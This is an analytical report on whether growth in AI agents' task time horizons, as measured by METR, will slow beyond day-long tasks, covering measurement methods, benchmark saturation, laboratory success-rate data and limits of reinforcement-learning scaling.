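# Arguments that the growth of AI agents' time horizons will slow beyond day-long tasks

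## What a time horizon measures and what slowing would mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. In 2019, the best language models could manage only tasks that take a skilled person a couple of seconds. By early 2026, the estimate for the best agents had passed a full working day. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, tracks this growth with a measure called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon of the leading agents has doubled every few months. Researchers disagree about whether this pace will continue once tasks take people days, weeks or months, which matters for predicting how soon AI systems could take over large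 parts of software development and research.

### How an agent works and how developers train it

An agent is built around a language model, which produces text and can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Software called the harness passes the task to the model, carries out the commands the model writes (such as running a test or opening a file), feeds back the results and repeats the cycle until the work is done or the budget runs out. The agent's tools are the programs the harness can operate, usually a command line and a file editor, and perhaps a web browser. When a long task fills the context window, the harness has to save notes and restart the model with those notes in place of the full history. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a book on the AI industry, compares today's models to consultants whom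 a client can hire only once each. Each consultant reads up on what the previous ones did, does a limited amount of work and is replaced by a new one.

Developers train the model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. This gives it general knowledge but little practice at pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that practice. The model makes many complete attempts, or rollouts, at a set of tasks. A grader, which can be an automatic test, another model or a person, scores each rollout, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This is easiest where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, RL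 drove the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. A mid-length task, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

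The researchers then timed skilled people doing the tasks. Most were engineers or security specialists, with about five years of experience on average, and they made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with continuous scores, the threshold for success was set at human performance.

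That leaves, for each agent, a cloud of successes and failures spread over tasks of known length. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to it:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

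Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is five times shorter, the curve gives it a success rate of 80% on two-hour tasks, 64% on five-hour tasks, 36% on twenty-hour tasks and 20% on fifty-hour tasks. Success declines gradually, with no sudden drop at ten hours.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first figures for that model: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, the latter about the same as for older models. Such a gap calls for some caution because both figures come from one two-parameter curve. One of the 2025 paper's main authors explained in a later note for METR that better results on very hard tasks can tilt the curve and lower the 80% figure.

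### What the number is not

An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current estimates. Conversely, an agent that runs for a week may be doing what a person could do in an afternoon.

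An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent could hold a job in which each day brings eight hours of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. The people who set the times also had no prior context for the tasks, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take someone who knows the project between half an hour and an hour and a half. Horizons also differ between fields. According to the METR author's note, they are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. And METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand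 times, not as a thousand-hour task.

A model may still fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some work is worth giving to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's task collections are far too small to measure a horizon at that success rate.

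### The trend so far

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizons of frontier models against their release dates, from GPT-2 at two seconds to OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time was roughly constant. They estimated it at 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. Extrapolating the line gives a 50% horizon of one working month, about 167 hours of human work, around mid-2029.

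That was the picture of March 2025, and it is now history. In January 2026 METR released a revised collection of 228 tasks, TH1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it. The recent doubling times came out shorter:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (original estimates kept for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
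| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

The 89-day doubling time differs from the older figures partly because the tasks changed. The new collection lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepens the trend line. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also warns that only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured human times, while the rest rely on estimates. If the estimates for the long tasks were all twice the true length, the last stretch of the line would include one doubling that never happened. Two years contain about eight doublings of 89 days, and removing one raises the doubling time to about 101 days. An error of that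 size would reduce the acceleration but not eliminate it. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026, after it had published these doubling times, so the 89-day figure may not be accurate to the day.

### Three meanings of slowing

People who expect growth to slow may have quite different things in mind, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

In this report, growth slows when the doubling time lengthens, even if the horizon gains more hours per month than before. Suppose the frontier horizon is 8 hours today and 16 hours in month 4. If it reaches 32 hours in month 8, the doubling time is a steady four months. If it reaches 32 hours only in month 10, the second doubling takes six months, so growth has slowed. Yet the horizon gains about 2.7 hours a month during that second doubling, up from 2 hours a month during the first.

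How much a slowdown of this kind matters depends on how much further time horizons have to grow. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes about 3.4 doublings, or ten months if each doubling takes 89 days and 22 months if each takes 196. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes seven doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate and 45 at the slower. A return to the old seven-month trend would therefore be a marked slowdown, but agents would still progress from two-day tasks to year-long ones in under four years.

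A different claim is that the horizon will approach a ceiling, a task length that agents of the present kind will never get past. If the ceiling were 64 hours, and growth started near a four-month doubling time and slowed along an S-shaped curve, the horizon would rise from 8 hours to 16 after 4.9 months and to 32 after 11.2. METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction, so this path would be hard to distinguish at first from the slowing series above, which eventually passes 100 hours. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the left half of such a curve looks so much like exponential growth that tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. A forecaster who believes in a ceiling needs an argument about what causes it, because the chart alone will not reveal the ceiling until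 very late.

Finally, the measure may stop being informative, whether or not agents keep improving. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it cannot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the TH1.1 tasks nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In that range, an apparent plateau may reflect a shortage of hard tasks, and a jump may depend on a handful of runs.

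The obvious fix is to add longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on TH2, a newer collection that includes some. But adding longer tasks does not settle how to define a long horizon, because most projects that occupy a person for months involve other people. The author's note for METR gives two possible meanings of a three-year horizon. It could mean that the agent can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's tasks at the time included no exchanges with a human, so they could not settle the question. Two forecasters who agree about everything an agent will be able to do in 2028 can therefore still give it different horizons, because they define the term differently.

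### The questions for a forecaster

Anyone who wants to project the horizon past a day has to take a position on the following, and the rest of the report goes through them in this order:

1. Has growth past day-long tasks already slowed?
2. How much of the speed since 2024 came from gains that developers can repeat, and how much from gains available only once?
3. Do long tasks demand anything beyond a chain of short ones?
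4. Are there enough records of multi-week work to train on?
5. Can graders check long outputs well enough for RL to work?
6. Must an agent learn on the job to finish a month of work?
7. How far do other people, new information and real events set the pace of long projects?
8. What have agents produced when their developers left them running for days or weeks?
9. Does a long agent run cost less than the human labour that it would replace?
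10. How should the answers combine into a forecast with dates and probabilities?

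## Checking whether growth past a day has already slowed

Benchmarks and workplace records gave different pictures of agents' progress in late 2026. METR's November update found that agents were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. Internal records from OpenAI and Google put the 80% horizon on ordinary research work at minutes, and at OpenAI it appears to be growing slowly. Much of the difference disappears when we compare the two at the same success rate and in the same kind of hours. The remaining doubt is mostly about work that needs judgment, for which nobody has a trend line.

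### Readings at the edge of the older tasks

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in early 2026, reached the limit of what TH1.1 can measure. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gave the figure as roughly 16 hours.

A lower bound like this is easy to misread as a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly before Mythos, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which Lee noted was only two months older. The figure for Mythos was only a third higher than the one for Opus 4.6, but neither increase is reliable. METR's David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The Mythos figure could not have been much higher whatever the model was capable of, because the test didn't have enough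 longer tasks.

The tasks ran out only at the 50% success level, though. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to claims that Mythos had broken the chart, since the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% success and still more at 95%. He was criticizing the excitement, but his objection also suggests checking for slowing with the 80% horizon, which was still well within the range of the tasks.

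METR's 80% horizon was nearly flat for seven months in 2025, but this was no guide to its growth in early 2026. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, listed the 80% horizon as 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 27 minutes, so the horizon grew by about a third, less than half a doubling, between o3 in April and Opus 4.5 in November. One commenter in the thread took the GPT-5 figure as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, one version of which put the horizon at four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right about the end of the year, but Mythos reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, nine times the Opus 4.5 figure. METR had changed its tasks in between, which raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 by 11%, so the change is unlikely to explain most of the jump.

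A false slowdown can also come from the conversion between human time and difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He let the data determine how difficulty for an AI varies with human time, rather than assuming that it rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

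The measured doubling time lengthened between two consecutive stretches of about nine months each. In its notes on TH1.1, METR (2026) put GPT-4o at 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 57 minutes on the new tasks, which is 3.5 doublings, or one about every 82 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Steady improvement would have produced much the same pattern, because most of the first stretch ran through the easy region that Fithian found and the second ran outside it. The comparison covers only three models, with wide error bars, so it cannot establish that the underlying rate was steady. It does show that a longer doubling time after the first hour need not mean that research progress weakened.

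The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes little because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

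An error that grows with task length does change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that more skilled people may have timed the harder tasks, though this could not be tested with the available data. Suppose the people who timed the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed 32 hours for the long tasks. An agent that advanced from the one-hour tasks to the long ones would have made five doublings, but the chart would show only four, so a true doubling time of 89 days would appear as 111 days. The bias would make growth look slower at the task lengths that matter here.

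### What METR's longer tasks add

METR created TH2 to address the shortage of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and still found some capabilities improving exponentially. This is the most direct evidence against a slowdown beyond a day, because an agent that has completed all the old tasks can still fail some of the new ones.

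As with TH1.1, the strength of this evidence depends on how accurately METR estimated the time people would need for the longest tasks. If those estimates are too high, time horizons would appear to have doubled more times than they did.

The additions could also bias the result the other way. If the added long tasks are more open-ended than the short ones, an agent may fail them because the goal is vague, not because the work is long. This would lower the newest models' measured horizons and make growth appear to slow. The switch to TH1.1 had already changed the measured trend, so anyone comparing a TH2 horizon with an older TH1.1 one should first check that METR ran the same model on both. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of the new task collection for a change in growth.

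Missing models are a less serious problem. METR explains on its current estimates page that limited staff time may delay its measurements or lead it to skip a release. Some months without new points on the chart are therefore not evidence of a plateau.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The laboratories' data come from work that their own staff gave to agents. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI estimated both how many hours of human work each task would need and whether the agent had succeeded. It describes the successes as work that agents did on their own, but stresses that people remain central to the research.

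These numbers help show whether growth has slowed, even without a fitted curve. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had done in March on tasks half as long (23%). If the tasks in the two months were comparable, the doubling time was shorter than seven months.

With METR's curve one can go further. Treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and the success rates give a horizon for each month:

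| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | about 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

The same four success rates thus give a doubling time of five months at 50% and a year and a half at 80%. The two differ because agents improved most on the long tasks. In March, the odds of success fell by half each time the task length doubled, but in October they fell by only 37%. This flatter curve widened the gap between the two horizons, so the 80% horizon grew more slowly. An agent can get much better at half-day tasks and still fail one in five short ones.

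The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row because it extrapolates the curve to 15-minute tasks from data on tasks at least seven times as long. The 50% row requires a much shorter extrapolation in March and none in October. It also depends fairly little on the shape of the curve. If the curve was as steep in October as in March, the doubling time is between 3.8 and 4.6 months. That is slower growth than the 89-day doubling time METR measured on its own tasks for models released since 2024, but faster than the original trend's seven months.

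A changing mix of tasks could still distort these results. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers gave agents only the monitoring and code-writing tasks, and monitoring went from 10% to 40% of requests, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any agent having improved. A shift of that size would account for much of OpenAI's reported gain.

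Changes in the mix of tasks can also make agents look worse. As researchers learn to trust an agent, they hand over work they would once have done themselves, so its success rate can fall even as it improves. OpenAI reports that the use of agents rose steeply in the autumn, so the requests probably changed too. Running the March agents on the October tasks would separate the effect of different requests from the effect of better agents. Without such a test, about five months is a reasonable central estimate of the doubling time, with wide uncertainty.

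### How far Naam's gap reaches

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of data. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. METR has not measured every recent model, so to compare these figures with what benchmarks would predict, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, each five-point increase on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. This method predicts horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates.

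Naam claims that the horizon on real work is far shorter than the benchmark horizon, and that the gap is widening. Only the second claim is about slowing. If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, or about five doublings, both horizons would grow equally fast, and real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months at a doubling time of four months. Naam notes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings.

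Part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled person new to the project. A specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges, and METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to their own researchers, a 16-minute task there could take METR's testers 160 minutes, and a nine-minute task 90 minutes. The gaps would then shrink from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4, or roughly two doublings. Naam is right that a tenfold correction doesn't close the gaps, but it does remove most of each one.

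By the same conversion, the OpenAI data may already cover work that takes longer than a day. A task that takes one of its researchers four to eight hours might take an outsider 20 to 40 hours at a ratio of five, and 40 to 80 at a ratio of ten. Agents' success on these tasks nearly tripled between March and October. If the ratios apply, OpenAI has been measuring multi-day tasks in METR's sense, and its results show no sign of a barrier. The conversion is rough, though, and familiarity with a project may save less time on tasks that even the researcher finds difficult.

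Ambiguous requests also lower the measured horizons, and they lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Suppose an agent follows the October curve in the table on sound requests, with a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If one request in ten is so unclear or impossible that nobody could meet it, the 50% horizon drops to 95 minutes and the 80% horizon drops to 6, because the agent must now succeed at 89% of the sound requests to reach 80% overall. If 15% of requests are bad, the 50% horizon is 78 minutes and the 80% horizon is 2. Beyond 20%, there is no 80% horizon. Naam corrected the OpenAI figure upwards for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and he reports that the uncertainty does not alter his main conclusions. Even so, slightly less care in how people write their requests could cancel a year of progress on this measure.

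The remaining claim is that the gap is growing. Google published results for only one period, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them. The evidence comes from OpenAI's results, in which Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. But at a doubling time of four months, the horizon would be expected to double only once in that period, and the effects just described can easily hide a factor of two. The earlier results, which cover January to July, can't simply be added to lengthen the series, because OpenAI changed its method after the September edition, *Research acceleration* (2026).

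Still, the slowdown Naam found is probably real. The 80% horizon also barely rises in the table above. For an employer who wants to leave an agent unattended, reliability on short tasks may matter more than occasional success on long ones, and by that standard progress at OpenAI in 2026 was slow. The 80% horizon on METR's chart also barely rose for months before Mythos raised it. The horizon on real work might catch up in the same way, but that is still uncertain. The record so far does not justify treating the 80% doubling time at OpenAI as the new rate for all horizons.

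According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete by more than a hundred times. This counts against the scenario but is not evidence of a slowdown, because the scenario assumed that growth would speed up, and steady growth would also have fallen short of it. Benchmark extrapolations can mislead in the opposite direction. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based it on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The estimate is not evidence that growth has continued beyond the tasks measured so far, because it assumes that the link between index points and doublings still holds there.

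### Work that a program cannot check

A slowdown could also be real without appearing on METR's chart. METR's older tasks are all scored automatically, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists this among the features that distinguish them from ordinary work. Formatting a task so that a program can score it makes the task less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few attach severe consequences to a mistake. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, since success at OpenAI also rose on work that its own researchers had assigned. But his list does identify the kinds of work in which a slowdown could go unnoticed.

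Suppose an agent's horizon is eight hours both for writing code and for deciding what is worth building, but the coding horizon doubles every four months and the other every twelve. After a year, the coding horizon is 64 hours and the other is 16. Projects that need both abilities will mostly fail well before 64 hours, yet a set of coding tasks would show a steady four-month doubling. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, warned of this when it looked for faster progress across several measures. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. Epoch AI saw no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models had no external tools, though it had too little earlier data to be confident.

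The November update began to fill this gap with two kinds of judgment task. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar exercise two months earlier in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), which included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly within a budget. Anyone can verify the running time in the contest, but competent people can disagree about the quality of an argument.

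Models were worse than people at rating the philosophical arguments. The results for their evaluation designs are less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR, or if the staff's judgment mostly concerned older models. Either way, agents improved within the year, but METR still could not rely on them to design its evaluations.

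A move from clearly below a bar to slightly above it doesn't show how fast they improved. It has no unit, so it can't be converted into a doubling time or compared with the coding trend. A gap between judgment and coding at one date could also exist if both were improving at the same rate. OpenAI, too, found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assigned than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection, and researchers disagree about what the difference means. Practical usefulness may not increase with intelligence from one release to the next. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, to be smarter than its predecessor but worse in many ways as a working tool. This is one user's impression of a single release, so it doesn't establish a trend.

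Matt Putz, who contributed to the update by Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster can therefore start by assuming that growth on checkable work will continue, but needs a separate estimate, with a wider range, for projects whose success depends on choosing the right thing to do.

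## Separating repeatable gains from one-time gains since 2024

Time horizons may have grown so fast since 2024 because of a one-time increase in RL training. Around then, developers began using RL on a large scale, first to train models to reason at length before answering and then to train them to use tools. RL initially made up a tiny part of training computation, so developers could increase it a hundredfold at little extra cost. They can't do this again once RL makes up half the cost of training. If nothing replaces this source of growth, time horizons should return towards their earlier pace of doubling every seven months.

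### How a small share runs out

Suppose a developer spends 1% as much computation on RL as on pretraining. It then increases RL tenfold every four months and leaves pretraining unchanged:

| Month | RL compute | Pretraining compute | Total | Growth of the total in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 1.1-fold |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

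RL catches up with pretraining in month 8, after growing a hundredfold while the total budget only doubled. The next tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. From month 8, RL can grow only as fast as the total budget, apart from at most one more doubling if it also takes over pretraining's half. If the budget grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in RL takes 20 months instead of four. If every tenfold increase also adds the same amount of capability, RL then contributes a fifth as much per month as it did before month 8.

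The starting share, the growth rates and the fixed gain per tenfold increase are all assumptions. The starting share matters least. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, RL would catch up only four months later. If RL grew tenfold every eight months instead of every four, it would catch up eight months later.

A February 2026 forecast applied this argument to METR's chart. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute spending. Under this forecast, horizons would keep the gain from the faster period after growth slowed. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, a gain equal to two extra years of growth at the old pace. Predicting a slowdown by returning to the old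 trend line, and not just to its slope, wrongly leaves out this gain.

### What more RL buys

Developers publish little about how much of their training compute goes to RL. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord collected the available clues in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. People in the field widely believed that OpenAI's o3 had used far less compute for RL than for pretraining. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that this model had used about equal amounts for each. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached an equal split but were probably close.

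The growth rate in the example has some support. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL training for o3 as for o1, whose full version came out four months earlier. Ord's comparisons are consistent with another tenfold increase for GPT-5, which came out four months after o3. This evidence covers only two increases at one company, and the second is inferred from performance.

Ord also used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much the extra RL improved capability. On AIME, a mathematics competition exam, letting a model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the RL line was half as steep, so the full climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. In general, multiplying RL by k helped about as much as multiplying the computation used to answer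 by √k.

Ord roughly estimated that RL would have to increase a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. He thought developers had already made an increase of about that size, which had at most doubled the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the cost by a million. He therefore allowed for one more jump from a further tenfold increase, but expected cheap RL scaling to end there.

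This is good evidence that developers can't sustain the pace by spending more on the same kind of RL, but weaker evidence that gains from RL will stop, because developers also improve their training methods, tasks and graders. A method that is ten times as efficient has the same effect as a tenfold increase in RL, without the extra spending. The slope also comes from exam problems that take people minutes, and it may be different for agents working on week-long tasks.

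### Testing for a break in the trend

If RL caused the speed-up, growth should have changed around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures of capability. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted later models, mainly those from the next six months.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's 50% horizon and an index built from mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code. A single straight line fitted it best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI notes that recent RL has not focused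 on this kind of setup, so the result fits the idea that progress sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks developers trained models to do.

The higher starting level was a one-time gain by definition. The steeper slope is harder to interpret, because a temporary RL boom would have produced the same slope while it lasted. Epoch AI's test can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. The test was mainly for acceleration, not a later return to the old pace, because six of its eight curves allow progress only to hold steady or speed up. It also can't isolate the effect of RL, since developers adopted heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

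### Other gains that may not repeat

Longer reasoning may have mattered more than RL itself. In one of Ord's examples, RL training improved a model's answers somewhat even at the same length, but it also made it worthwhile for the model to reason at about 30 times the length, which brought a much larger gain. Moving from brief answers to long reasoning is a one-time change. Developers can still lengthen the reasoning or let several agents work on a problem at once, but a company pays for that extra computation every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once.

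Some gains from better harnesses are one-time, while others may be repeatable. The first harness that let a model run a command and read the result turned a text generator into an agent, which can happen only once. Later improvements, such as better notes for restarting a model whose context window has filled, remove narrower obstacles. Lasting memory and teams of agents that divide up a project could add more, but nobody knows how much. Running an old model in a new harness would show how much of a measured gain came from the harness.

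Once developers have made code a large part of RL, they cannot make it a much larger part. The obvious next step is to train models just as intensively in other fields, such as law or biology, but this would not help the coding horizon in the same way. If developers moved their effort to those fields, METR's chart might show a slowdown even as agents became useful for more kinds of work, because its tasks are nearly all in software.

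The record since 2024 can also support optimism about successors to RL. According to the February forecast, time horizons started growing faster even though spending on computation did not. Developers had found a method that raised capability using only a small fraction of their budget. If they find another, spending on it can also start small and multiply quickly. A forecaster who expects growth to slow therefore has to argue that the next such method will arrive too late to prevent the slowdown, not just that RL has no room left to scale up.

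### Anthropic's pace in 2026

By Ord's estimates, the period when labs could scale up RL at low cost was nearly over by late 2025, so growth should have slowed in 2026. METR's chart showed no slowdown in the months that followed. The 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least three times that of Claude Opus 4.5, released only months earlier, and growth on checkable tasks was still exponential in METR's November update.

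METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That earlier period covers much of the RL boom, so if the boom had ended and nothing had replaced it, Anthropic's pace should have fallen below its earlier level.

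METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Their main published measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

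The estimated speedup varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A doubled pace on the index would halve the doubling time of horizons only if each index point still added as many doublings as before.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This alone doesn't rule out a shift towards RL as the cause, since in the example above RL grows a hundredfold while total compute only doubles. But METR also saw compute figures for separate parts of training, and it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Its guess was about 80%, although it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI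 as an assistant, and it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reported disagreements within the METR team.

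### A large training run, catching up and spending

Ord has challenged the estimate by pointing to another one-time gain. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a single jump in capability. Adjusted for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

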